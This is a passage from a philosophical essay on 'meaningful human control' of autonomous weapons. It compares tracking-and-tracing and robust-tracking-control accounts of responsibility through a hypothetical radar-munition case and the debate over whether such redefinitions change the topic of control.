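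Fischer and Ravizza, whose notion of control Matthias had mentioned in a note, gave an influential answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), whose subtitle is *A Theory of Moral Responsibility*. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise it, a person is responsible for an action only if she had guidance control over it, which has two parts:

- The mechanism that led to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. A person who decides in this way would recognise a strong reason to act, or to refrain, and would follow it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
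- The mechanism must be her own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of this, and her evidence supports both views.

An agoraphobic who fails to go out and help someone in the street lacks the first part. He accepts that he ought to help, but the phobia makes it extremely difficult to act on that reason. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons very well and still lack the second part, because the way he decides is not really his. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, so she cannot blame it, and others can hold her accountable for the result.

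None of this requires that she could have done otherwise. The first part refers to what would happen in other circumstances only to establish what the actual mechanism is like. Suppose a sentry stays at his post because he thinks he should, and does not know that someone has locked the gate behind him, so he could not have left. If he would have tried to leave for a good enough reason, such as a fire in the barracks, he still has guidance control over his staying and is responsible for it.

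Fischer and Ravizza fitted their conditions to cases in which people ordinarily excuse someone, such as brain lesions, drug addiction and coercive threats. Their theory would not be wrong just because engineers use the word "control" differently, but for the same reason, its success with people does not show that it captures control over machines. Anyone who applies it to weapons has to show that it still makes sense when the mechanism is no longer inside one person.

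### From a person's mind to a weapon

The transfer takes four steps.

1. A person is responsible for an action only if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is her own.
2. The mechanism need not lie entirely inside her head. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists, such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, describe the human mind as extending into tools and surroundings, and we can think of control in the same way.
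3. An autonomous weapon is part of the mechanism through which people carry out military actions, together with its operators, its interfaces and the institutions that govern its use.
4. The two conditions therefore apply to this whole system. It has to respond to reasons, and somebody has to own it.

The second step need not be as controversial as it sounds. A general acts through her staff, and we can assess whether the staff respond to her reasons without believing that they are part of her mind. Wood (2025) makes a related argument in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. The choice of a compatibilist theory also helps, because a compatibilist has no reason to think, as a libertarian might, that responsibility disappears as soon as a decision passes to something without the special human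 power.

The bigger change is from one person to many. For Fischer and Ravizza, the reasons and the mechanism belong to the same person, but a weapon has designers, programmers, commanders and operators, who may have different reasons and know different things about it. The two Delft philosophers therefore had to reformulate both conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

### The tracking condition

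For the first, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A television viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, comes back to see Federer win match point, and switches off. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had won. When play resumes, Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and well founded, but he does not know it, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. According to Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not if it were false.

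A weapon should track the facts in this way. It should register children at the target if, and only if, they are there. It should also track human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the people behind it had reason to call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two requirements in their first necessary condition of meaningful human control. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software separate a human being from the effects. They expect that people will have to set a reasonable threshold, short of perfection, for how reliably a system must respond.

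A system can give the right results while tracking the wrong thing. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The munition in the radar case has a similar defect, because radar signals are a good sign of the enemy only while nobody else is transmitting.

The definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A weapon that sometimes fails to respond to its operator can still satisfy the definition if it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others along the chain. Those reasons can be bad. The two philosophers describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They think that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it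 responds to her reasons, and that she is clearly guilty. Deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral judgment, so two people can accept the definition and disagree about whether a particular weapon satisfies it.

### The tracing condition

The second condition uses an idea found in most theories of responsibility, that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With complex technology, the person who made the earlier choice may be someone other than the operator. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do, or have someone check it for her. If she could have done so and did not, her responsibility for a crash traces back to that failure. But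 she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was at fault, responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

The condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw from this is that at least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may bring about; and
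- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her in moral terms because of those effects and her own role.

The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the programmers know the limits of a weapon but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they had too little training. Nobody intends misuse, and together they have all the necessary knowledge, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control and there is a responsibility gap.

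Being "in a position to understand" is a weak requirement, since a commander could meet it without ever having thought about it. The two philosophers ask more of actual commanders. They hold that a weapon may be out of control if commanders do not feel that its actions are their own, however strict their legal duty, and they cite evidence that people who depend on computers for their decisions feel less responsible for the results. They also intend tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, and reject the idea that it only helps to find someone to blame afterwards. Responsibility is therefore not the only purpose of their account, which was also meant from the start to avoid unreasonable risks.

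### Why intervention is neither sufficient nor necessary

Someone may be able to intervene in part of a process but not influence the part that matters most morally. Or she may know too little to use her power well, like the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. The Delft philosophers conclude that neither being in the loop nor making a substantial causal contribution is enough for meaningful human control. They compare a system that fails to track reasons to an action taken under a strong drug, which a human mind causes but does not govern rationally. They find some support for their conclusion in the law, where civil liability sometimes requires only simple causal control, but criminal responsibility typically also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could hold an operator criminally responsible merely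 because he had a button, but this might be unfair to him and hard for courts to enforce.

The argument that intervention is not necessary begins with an earlier disagreement. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell insisted that a human must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures can stay in control with no operator in the attack stage. They will use the weapon only where they can expect it to behave as they intend, and if they use it elsewhere, we can trace responsibility to their decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control does not have to be close to the effects in space and time.

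They do not agree that existing procedures are enough for any future weapon. A commander has to understand what she is deploying. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had written that she would need to consider the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how well an enemy could tamper with its software, how well trained its operators are, and whether her staff could deactivate it immediately if necessary. So the power to stop the weapon is still one of the facts she has to take into account, but a weapon without it can be acceptable if other arrangements make up for the loss.

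One such arrangement is to change the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. A commander can do something similar by choosing an area without civilian radars, though she has less power over who enters it than a road authority has over a lane. The two philosophers did not think that the robots of 2018 could be allowed to start attacks on their own in an unstructured environment, because those robots could not follow the reasoning that distinction and proportionality require. They left open only the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon could one day be under meaningful human control if its use were restricted to suitable operations.

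### Near and distant reasons

If so many people's reasons may count, designers need a way to sort them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. They draw on philosophers of action, such as Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman, who explain the same behaviour by both near and distant intentions. When a car turns right, the nearest reason is the driver's intention to turn right. Her plan to drive home is more distant, and traffic laws and her society's values are more distant still. Near reasons are usually simpler, and distant ones affect the car through nearer ones. A driver can therefore have the distant reason without forming the near one, just as a train passenger can plan to reach a city without deciding when to brake.

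The scale helps explain why being able to intervene is not always enough. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, driving on "autopilot", failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and crashed into it. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his near reasons and he had operational control. But he also intended to arrive safely. According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the car was not designed to respond to that more distant reason, because it could detect neither the lorry nor his inability to intervene. It could have slowed down and pulled over after he ignored its warnings.

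They also claim that a delay between a reason and the system's response does not affect the scale. Their example is a vehicle on Mars that steers away from a crater about 14 minutes after someone on Earth intends it to. Matthias had used such a delay to argue that the technician was not in control. The two views are compatible because the scale only ranks reasons by their relative distance. A vehicle that turns after falling into the crater has not responded to the reason for turning, wherever that reason is on the scale.

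The scale also does not settle which reasons should take priority when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make moral decisions. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* later argued that a system has to track the reasons people really have, which may differ from what they happen to intend.

### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring tracking and tracing closer to engineering practice. This larger Delft group, which included van den Hoven, proposed four properties for systems in which humans and AI work together:

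1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate, and it stays inside that domain.
2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
3. The responsibility that a human is given matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

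The first property extends a concept from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and weather for which an automated car is designed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, but its morally acceptable domain is hammering nails. The munition's technical domain might be any area within its range, and its moral domain only those parts where nobody is likely to switch on a civilian radar.

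The group's engineers, philosophers and designers came up with these properties by brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring, so the properties are proposals that still need testing. Work on them continues at Delft, where Suryana (2026) wrote a dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, on how to apply the approach to cars.

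The third property, that a person's responsibility should match her control, seems to bring back a more ordinary notion of control. The property would be almost empty if "control" simply meant whatever makes a person responsible. It is useful to an engineer only if there is some way to find out what a person can do with the system before deciding what she is responsible for.

### Himmelreich on orders and outcomes

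Himmelreich, then at Stanford, wanted to refute the argument for responsibility gaps on its own terms. He grants that responsibility requires control, and he chooses a demanding definition of control so that nobody can accuse him of making things too easy. A person has what he calls robust tracking control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give for which both of these conditionals are true:

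1. If she were to give the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If she were not to give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

An order here can be anything that sets the weapon its task, such as entering the details of a mission. The idea of tracking again comes from Nozick, but here the outcome depends on whether somebody gave an order, whereas on the Delft account the system responds to reasons. The weapon does not have to be sensitive to moral considerations. Himmelreich models his notion on what Fischer and Ravizza call regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza think this is more control than responsibility requires. But the person needs this power only when she gives the order, because neither conditional requires her to be able to do anything afterwards.

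If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls whether it is bombed. It is different if she orders a weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs one of them. In similar situations, the weapon might have attacked another target or none, so the first conditional is false for this particular bombing. Himmelreich concludes that she does not control it. (Strictly, this does not follow, because he offers his definition only as a sufficient condition, and failing a sufficient condition does not show that someone lacks control.)

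However, he thinks that the commander does control a more general outcome, which he calls probabilistic. He imagines a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills exactly one of two victims. The killer can't control whether the first victim dies, but he does control whether one of the two dies, and that is enough to make him responsible. In the same way, the commander controls whether there is a risk that the weapon will bomb someone, and she can be responsible for taking that risk.

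The comparison overstates the commander's control. "One of the two victims dies" is false if the killer does nothing, but Himmelreich describes the commander's outcome as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", which is true whatever she does. It becomes something she can control only because he adds that the weapon is deployed in either case. She therefore controls the deployment of a weapon that may or may not attack something. This is real control, and Sparrow never denied that she had it, but he did deny that it makes her responsible for the deaths.

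Himmelreich accepts that the commander is not responsible for the particular bombing as such. He notes that three claims cannot all be true: the commander lacks control over the particular outcome, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for that outcome. He rejects the third. He mainly uses "responsibility" to mean having to answer for what one did. For example, if the commander of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save a climber, and the climber and a ranger die, she has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, even if nobody should blame her.

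Other philosophers reject one of the other two claims. Himmelreich thinks that anyone who accepts guidance control can reject the first, because on that weaker notion the commander seems to control the particular bombing. He counts theories of tracing among those that reject the second, since they allow people to be responsible for things they could no longer control, as in the case of the drunk driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead make tracing one of the conditions of control, so the disagreement about the drunk driver is probably only about whether to use the word "control" for his connection to the crash.

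### The radar case on both accounts

In version A of the radar case, whether the commander had robust tracking control depends on how we describe what happened. Take the outcome "this radar is hit". Without her order it would not have been, so the second conditional is true. But in many similar situations the radar stays silent for those 40 minutes and the munition never finds it, so the first conditional is false. Now take the outcome "whatever emits in the area is hit", or more exactly, "the munition searches the area and hits the first radar it detects, if there is one". If the munition is reliable, this happens whenever she gives the order and never when she does not, so she controls it. (The description has to include the search. Otherwise it would be true without any order whenever nobody transmits.)

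Both descriptions are correct, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between them. Himmelreich also does not define which situations are relevantly similar. If we compare only situations in which the civilian radar comes on and the munition detects it first, the first conditional is also true for "this radar is hit". He would choose the general description. The commander would then have to answer for the risk of sending a munition that hits whatever emits, but not for the loss of this radar. People who worked at the radar might find this unsatisfactory, though an inquiry would probably ask her the same questions either way.

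In version B the operator's veto works as an order. If he gives it within eight seconds, this radar is spared; otherwise it is destroyed. The same holds in similar situations, which are those where the symbol is already on his screen. He therefore has robust tracking control over whether this radar survives, which the commander in version A lacked. He has this control even though he does not know what the symbol stands for, because Himmelreich treats knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility.

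On the Delft account, the verdict depends on which reasons count. In version A, the munition responds well to the commander's nearest reason, which is to hit a transmitting radar in the area, because it does not strike without a signal. Assuming that she wanted to disable enemy air defences and spare civilians, it does not respond to that more distant reason, nor can it by itself respond to the legal rule that protects civilian objects, because it would hit the radar whoever owned it.

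But the condition applies to the munition together with the people and procedures around it. If the commander's staff looked for civilian radars, and would have changed the search area had they found one, the system responded to the reason to spare civilians until launch. After launch, it could no longer respond to that reason if a civilian radar came on. Whether the system was responsive enough depends on how likely that was. It might be responsive enough in an empty desert but not near an airport, and the condition becomes harder to satisfy the longer the munition searches.

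A commander who did not care about civilians would pass more easily. If she wanted to destroy everything that emits in the area, whoever owned it, the munition would do exactly what she wanted. By analogy with the unlawful attack that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, it would therefore be under meaningful human control. This seems strange if control is supposed to make a weapon acceptable, but less so if it is supposed to show who is responsible, since the callous commander is clearly to blame for the destruction of the radar and the careful one may not be.

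The tracing condition is easier to apply. A commander satisfies it in both versions if she knows that the munition cannot tell a civilian radar from a military one and that she will have to answer for what it hits. If she wrongly believes it can tell them apart, and its engineers know it can't but don't think they are responsible for how it is used, this is a case of split knowledge and nobody satisfies the condition.

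The veto in version B makes little difference on this account. It lets the system respond to some reasons that arise after the launch, such as a ceasefire announced by radio. But the operator would act on the reason to spare a civilian radar only if he could recognise it as civilian, and his screen shows only a symbol. In this respect he is like the Tesla driver, who could have braked but did not react to the lorry. The operational definition, by contrast, treats the veto as the main difference between the two versions.

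### What the two accounts keep and drop

In ordinary cases, such as driving an old car, control combines several things that come apart in autonomous weapons.

| Part of ordinary control | Tracking and tracing | Robust tracking control |
|---|---|---|
| The person can intervene while the thing is running | Drops it as a requirement | Drops it as a requirement |
| What happens depends on what the person decides | Keeps it in a changed form: behaviour varies with human reasons, which need not be those of the person who gives the order | Keeps it, for a suitably described outcome |
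| The thing does what the person wants | Keeps it for the people whose reasons count | Drops it: the outcome may be the opposite of what she intended |
| The person understands the thing | Keeps it for at least one person | Drops it from control and treats it as a separate condition of responsibility |
| One person has all of this | Drops it: the reasons and the understanding may belong to different people | Keeps it for the parts that remain |

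People sometimes call things controlled when no one has the power to intervene, too, as with a controlled explosion. They also say a ship is under control when no single person controls it, because the captain sets the course and only the engineer understands the engines. But then they say that the crew controls the ship, whereas Sparrow had asked which person we should put on trial.

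## The charge of changing the topic and the reply, 2022 to 2023

Once philosophers had defined control over a weapon in a way that didn't require anyone to be able to stop it, people could reasonably ask whether they were still discussing control. Veluwenkamp and colleagues report that proponents of meaningful human control are sometimes accused of "no longer talking about control, but about something else". They name no critic and quote no text, so their report gives the charge only in the words of people who reject it. Veluwenkamp had himself worked on the four properties for engineers. Trabucco's objection is similar, since she holds that control must affect what a system does and that responsibility is a separate matter. But she was objecting to accountability as an item on a list, not to tracking and tracing.

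Veluwenkamp and colleagues think the complaint is about relevance. Suppose a minister asks whether anyone could have called back the munition in version A of the radar case. A philosopher answers that the munition, together with the people around it, responded to the relevant human reasons, and that the commander understood what it could do. Both claims may be true, but the minister still does not know whether anyone could have called it back. Veluwenkamp and colleagues concede that an analysis of meaningful human control might not be relevant if we are mainly interested in the conception of control we currently use, but they think we should be interested in something else.

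### Strawson's objection to Carnap

The objection is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. Rudolf Carnap wanted philosophers to replace vague everyday concepts with exact, scientific ones, as a physicist replaces "warm" with a temperature in degrees. He called this explication. In 1963 Peter Strawson objected that explication cannot solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. If someone says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart, even a good physiology textbook will not help him. Belleri, in *‘You’re changing the subject’* (2024), traces the present debate back to this criticism.

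Philosophers now mostly discuss the objection as part of conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing and revising concepts by how well they serve a purpose, rather than only describing how people use them. For example, a society that reserves marriage for a man and a woman may have a clear concept of marriage. But if the purpose of marriage is to give close relationships a special legal and social status, people may conclude that a concept that includes same-sex couples would serve that purpose better.

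Herman Cappelen describes the worry that such revisions leave the old questions unanswered and give us only "the illusion of an answer" (quoted in McPherson and Plunkett 2024). Sally Haslanger proposed defining women by their oppressed position in society because she thought this would help fight injustice, but she too acknowledged the risk of answering questions that nobody had asked.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the objection is. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, nobody has dealt with it in a fully satisfactory way in over sixty years. Haslanger (2020) writes in *How Not to Change the Subject* that she finds the debate over whether conceptual engineering is even possible confusing, because the participants start from such different positions.

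According to Belleri, changing the subject would be bad because it cuts an inquiry short: answers that use the new concept don't settle questions people asked with the old one. It also causes misunderstandings between people who use the old concept and people who use the new one. With weapons, the misunderstandings may be the worse problem. If a government announces that its munitions are under meaningful human control, many listeners will assume that someone can call the munitions back.

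### One concept of justice and several conceptions

The reply uses John Rawls's distinction, in *A Theory of Justice*, between a concept and a conception. People disagree about which principles are just, but they share the concept of justice because they all see the need for principles that assign basic rights and duties and settle how to distribute the benefits and burdens of living together. Each set of principles is a conception of justice, a precise way of spelling out the general idea. Rawls's own conception is justice as fairness. Someone who thinks a just society is the one with the greatest total happiness has a different conception, and can argue with Rawls about which is right.

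A definition can also be so different that it is no longer about justice. Veluwenkamp and colleagues give the example of someone who identifies justice with a blue sky. This person is talking about something else, not offering an unusual view of justice. Rawls and his opponent are discussing the same topic because their principles both serve to assign rights and duties, which a blue sky does not do.

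Veluwenkamp and colleagues call this approach pragmatic. We first settle what function the concept should have in the context, then choose the conception that fulfils it best. The alternative is to look for the concept that best fits the structure of reality, but they think this would not help with control. In some cases, the driver of a semi-autonomous car has causal control over it but lacks meaningful human control. Since both descriptions are true in such cases, we can only choose between them by asking what we want the concept for.

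### The reply in two parts

Veluwenkamp and colleagues answer the charge with two claims:

1. In the current context, we should be interested in those conceptions of control that are suitably related to attributions of responsibility.
2. For autonomous intelligent systems, meaningful human control performs this function best.

The claim about purpose determines which conceptions are on topic, and the claim about fit determines which of those is best. Only the claim about purpose answers the charge, because a rule could be excellent for deciding whom to hold responsible and still have nothing to do with control. Someone could also accept the claim about purpose and reject the claim about fit, as Himmelreich probably would, since he proposed robust tracking control for the same purpose.

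The evidence for the claim about fit is that operational control leads to verdicts that conflict with our moral judgements. A driver using adaptive cruise control can still brake, so he has operational control and is a candidate for blame, even if he did not know enough to use the brake well. Nobody has operational control of a fully autonomous car, so nobody could be responsible for an accident, and it seems to follow that such cars should be forbidden. Veluwenkamp and colleagues also find this result unwelcome.

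But Sparrow reasons in the same way about autonomous weapons and accepts the conclusion that they are unethical, without taking it as a sign that anything is wrong with the concept of control. The conflict between the concept and the systems does not show whether to revise the concept or reject the systems. People will choose according to whether they are more confident in the concept or in the view that autonomous systems can be acceptable.

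Veluwenkamp and colleagues intend the new conception only for this context. Tracking and tracing refer to design histories and to systems made up of people and machines, so they don't help us determine whether someone controls her own bodily movements. A philosopher who thinks that the best conception of a concept must be the same everywhere would have to say that ordinary control and meaningful human control are different topics. Veluwenkamp and colleagues find this highly implausible, given our purposes. But that judgment assumes the claim about purpose, so it adds no support for the claim.

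### Rules of inference and design requirements

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven develop the same reasoning for engineers. They explain the content of a word by the inferences that its users ought to accept. The rules that they ascribe to Sparrow take us from responsibility to control, and from control to causal influence. For Himmelreich they keep the rule about responsibility and replace the other:

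A is responsible for outcome O → A controls O

A controls O → O tracks A's decisions

Suppose someone says that Yantha is responsible for a drone's bombing of innocent people. On both Sparrow's and Himmelreich's views, the speaker ought to accept that Yantha controlled the bombing. The speaker then has to accept, on Sparrow's rules, that Yantha could causally influence the bombing and, on Himmelreich's, that whether it happened depended on Yantha's decision. The views share the rule connecting responsibility with control, which is supposed to keep them on the same topic.

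Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven then apply the rules in a value hierarchy, which engineers use to turn moral values into more specific norms and then into design requirements. In their example, the value is that we can hold someone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and the norm is that someone must have control. If control means operational control, designers have to make it possible for a human to influence the weapon causally, which Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven consider impossible for a fully autonomous weapon. If it means robust tracking control, the outcome has to track a human's decisions, which might be possible with an autonomous weapon. For the munition in the radar case, engineers would have to work on a radio link and an abort command to provide operational control, and on reliability and a narrower search to provide robust tracking control.

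Because the shared rule only makes control necessary for responsibility, it doesn't imply that someone with control is responsible. A conception of control on which every taxpayer controls every weapon of her country's army would never violate the rule. To exclude such conceptions, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven add that if control matters for responsibility, its function should make clear that a person who has it is "an appropriate candidate for responsibility attributions".

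Their rule for Himmelreich makes robust tracking control necessary, whereas he offered it as sufficient for control. Meeting the requirement at the bottom of the hierarchy removes one obstacle to holding someone responsible for a weapon, but other conditions for responsibility may still not be met. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven therefore claim only that weapons meeting the requirement are compatible with justified attributions of responsibility.

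### The function control has and the function it should have

The claim about purpose is about what we *should* be interested in, but the charge is about what people were discussing. If campaigners and governments were discussing whether anyone could stop a weapon, the charge would be correct even if they should have been discussing responsibility.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's method seems to allow for this difference. It begins with a discovery phase, in which philosophers find out what function a concept has now, either from typical examples of its use or from its history. In a justificatory phase they ask whether it should have that function, and in a constructive phase they look for the conception that best fulfils the chosen function. But Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven do not carry out the discovery phase for control. They take its function from Sparrow's argument, where control is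 what someone needs in order to be responsible. In their longer example, about freedom in social media, they assume a plausible function.

The assumption is reasonable for the debate that Matthias and Sparrow started, because both use control to decide whether anyone is responsible. It is less reasonable for the debate in Geneva, where accountability was one of several elements of meaningful human control. Whether a definition changes the topic may therefore depend on which debate we take to be the original.

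Proponents could say that responsibility is the function control ought to have, whatever function it has had so far. But this is hard to reconcile with their account of topics. In the 2023 paper, two conceptions belong to the same topic if and only if they fulfil the same function, so giving a concept a new function would change the topic. Yet Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven describe Haslanger's work on race and gender as keeping a concept and changing its function, which their criterion seems to rule out.

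Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, describe the proponents' project more charitably. They think philosophers of technology typically want to preserve a concept's function when a new technology disrupts it, not to improve it. In this case, machines that act by themselves have disturbed the old connection between control and responsibility, and meaningful human control restores it. This reading is attractive, but it works only if the function of the concept of control was already to attribute responsibility.

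### Whether a shared function is enough

Even if the function is the same, the topic may not be. Veluwenkamp and colleagues admit this in a note to the 2022 paper, where they say only that having the same function is sometimes a reason to think the topic is the same, and that other factors may decide in other contexts. The 2023 paper uses a stronger criterion, though it describes this as a rough assumption. The earlier paper's caution seems wiser, because a report on bicycles does not answer a question about buses, even though both can get someone to work.

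Belleri argues that an appeal to function cannot settle the matter, because there is usually more than one legitimate way to describe a function. We can describe the function of marriage broadly, as classifying unions in which two adults take on certain commitments to each other, or narrowly, as classifying such unions within the norms of a particular society at a particular time. When marriage came to include same-sex couples, its function stayed the same on the broad description but changed on the narrow one. The narrow description is no less legitimate, and it allows us to infer more about the institution.

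The function of control over weapons can also be described broadly or narrowly. On the broad description, it is to identify people we may hold responsible for what a weapon does. The narrow description includes only people we may hold responsible because they could have stopped the weapon. Meaningful human control can serve the broad function but not the narrow one. A proponent will choose the broad description and a critic the narrow one, and neither choice is a mistake.

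Belleri finds the same problem in other attempts to show that a topic has stayed the same. Suppose one person calls some leaves green because they are olive green, and another calls them green because they are laurel green. The two people are talking about the same thing on a loose view of subject matter, but about different things on a strict view. An objector who has not said which view she means can always retreat to the strict one. Belleri considers this unfair and thinks we may dismiss the objection as philosophers currently state it, though the practical warnings about confusion remain useful.

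The charge as Veluwenkamp and colleagues report it is vague in this way, but a critic can easily make it precise. She can say that the original question was whether a human being could prevent a particular strike after launch, and that an account in terms of tracking and tracing does not answer it. Pointing out a broader topic that both sides share does not help against this version of the charge.

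Belleri's earlier *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* points out that people can begin an inquiry in a "semantically conservative" way, allowing no changes of meaning. The discussion of meaningful human control was not conservative in that sense, since Article 36 had invited states to define the phrase, but it is doubtful that the invitation extended to the meaning of "control" itself.

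### A register of people who take the blame

Suppose an army keeps a register, which an officer signs before each launch to take the blame for whatever the munition hits. The register assigns responsibility clearly, but nobody would say the officer controls the munition by signing. He may be in another country and may never have seen such a munition. If a conception of control only had to be suitably related to attributions of responsibility, "having signed the register" would qualify, and might be a better conception than tracking and tracing because it leaves little doubt about who is responsible.

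The natural answer is that control must make the attribution of responsibility fair. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven presumably mean this when they require an *appropriate* candidate. The officer has agreed to take the blame but does not deserve it, and the same is true of whoever signs Champagne and Tonkens's blank check.

However, fairness alone does not single out control. It is usually unfair to blame small children, the seriously deluded, and people who act under threat. Being an adult therefore helps to make blame fair, but it is not a conception of control. The register can also be a fair way to assign some kinds of responsibility. If the officer is a volunteer who understands the risks and is well paid to bear them, he can hardly complain when he has to pay compensation, even though he does not control the munition.

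Defining control as whatever makes blame fair would also be circular if the only test of fairness were whether the person had enough control. Proponents can avoid this by starting with cases where we are already reasonably sure who could fairly be blamed, such as version B, where few people would blame the operator. A conception of control is then better if it fits more of these judgements.

The register does not connect the officer to the weapon's behaviour. The munition will hit the same radar whoever signs, and whatever he thinks about it. So the claim about purpose must add the condition that a conception is on topic only if it makes attributions of responsibility fair because of how people's decisions or reasons affect what the system does. Tracking clearly meets this condition, because it requires that the weapon would have behaved differently if the relevant human reasons had been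 different. Robust tracking control also meets it.

This addition makes the reply much stronger, but the reply no longer relies on function alone. Meaningful human control is now on topic partly because it resembles what people ordinarily call control. The note in the 2022 paper is consistent with this. A critic may then ask how close the resemblance has to be, and whether a conception that leaves out the power to intervene is close enough.

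### Knowledge as a part of control

The standard view treats control and awareness as two separate conditions of blame. But Veluwenkamp and colleagues say that a distinctive feature of meaningful human control is that it accounts for the epistemic conditions, which it does through tracing. So meaningful human control seems to cover both conditions of responsibility, or at least a good part of both, and might be more accurately called a conception of what responsibility requires.

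This has a practical disadvantage. When the operator in version B lets the munition destroy a civilian radar, engineers can see that they need to improve the screen if we say that he had control but did not know what he was looking at. In a system that gave him excellent information but no veto, they would need to add a veto. If we say only that meaningful human control was missing in both cases, we still have to find out which part was missing, and for that we need the narrower notion again.

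Proponents can reply that ordinary control also involves some knowledge. Someone who presses buttons at random in a cockpit does not control the aircraft, even though every button works. Matthias also made knowledge of the relevant facts part of control, and nobody accuses him of changing the topic. This reply supports the requirement that somebody understand what the weapon can do.

It does not defend the further requirement, taken from Fischer and Ravizza, that she must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her in moral terms. This may well be a sensible condition of responsibility, but a joyrider who cannot see why anyone should blame him for taking a car still controls it while he drives. Philosophers of free will have used "control" in this extended sense since at least 1998, but engineers and diplomats have not, and the charge of changing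 the topic is most convincing here.

### When someone must be able to act

The comparison with operational control depends on the rule that if someone has control over an outcome, they can causally influence it. The commander in version A meets this condition simply by launching the munition, since Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's full wording covers anyone who "is (or has been) able to causally influence" the outcome. The rule therefore cannot explain why Sparrow denies that commanders have control, although Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven use it to explain his denial.

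The problem has persisted. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, quotes Veluwenkamp's 2025 definition, which makes past or present causal influence both necessary and sufficient for operational control. The commander certainly has operational control over the destruction of the radar under that definition, but she loses it as soon as the munition is in the air under the wording of the 2022 paper, which refers only to a present ability to intervene.

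Sparrow's view therefore needs a time restriction. It should require that a person be able to influence the outcome at the time when the weapon's target is determined. Requiring influence until the moment the outcome happens would be too strict, because nobody could then control where a shell lands, yet Sparrow holds artillery officers responsible. Apart from errors and gusts of wind, a shell's target is determined when the officer aims and fires. The munition's target is determined when the sensor picks up a signal, perhaps half an hour after the launch. The commander in version A can do nothing at that moment, whereas the operator in version B has eight seconds to act. Sparrow does not put it this way, but the restriction fits what he says about weapons that choose their own targets.

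The restriction makes it easier to see how far each new conception departs from operational control. Himmelreich moves the relevant time back to when the commander gives the order, and makes up for this by describing the outcome more generally. People already speak of controlled explosions in much the same way, so this looks like a disagreement about control rather than a change of topic.

The charge is stronger against the Delft account of tracking and tracing than against Himmelreich's, although neither requires the power to intervene. Veluwenkamp and colleagues say that because the system only has to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, an agent does not also have to influence its actions causally. A weapon might respond to the reasons of a legislator who has never heard of it.

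### Admitting to a new concept

Proponents could also accept the charge. Veluwenkamp and colleagues agree that conceptual engineers sometimes change the topic, and that this can be good. Miranda Fricker, for example, introduced the concept of epistemic injustice for the wrong done to someone in her capacity as a knower. People had lacked a concept that covered such cases, and Fricker did not have to show that they had been talking about epistemic injustice all along. Belleri likewise allows that a conceptual engineer can "own" a change of subject where it is unavoidable or welcome.

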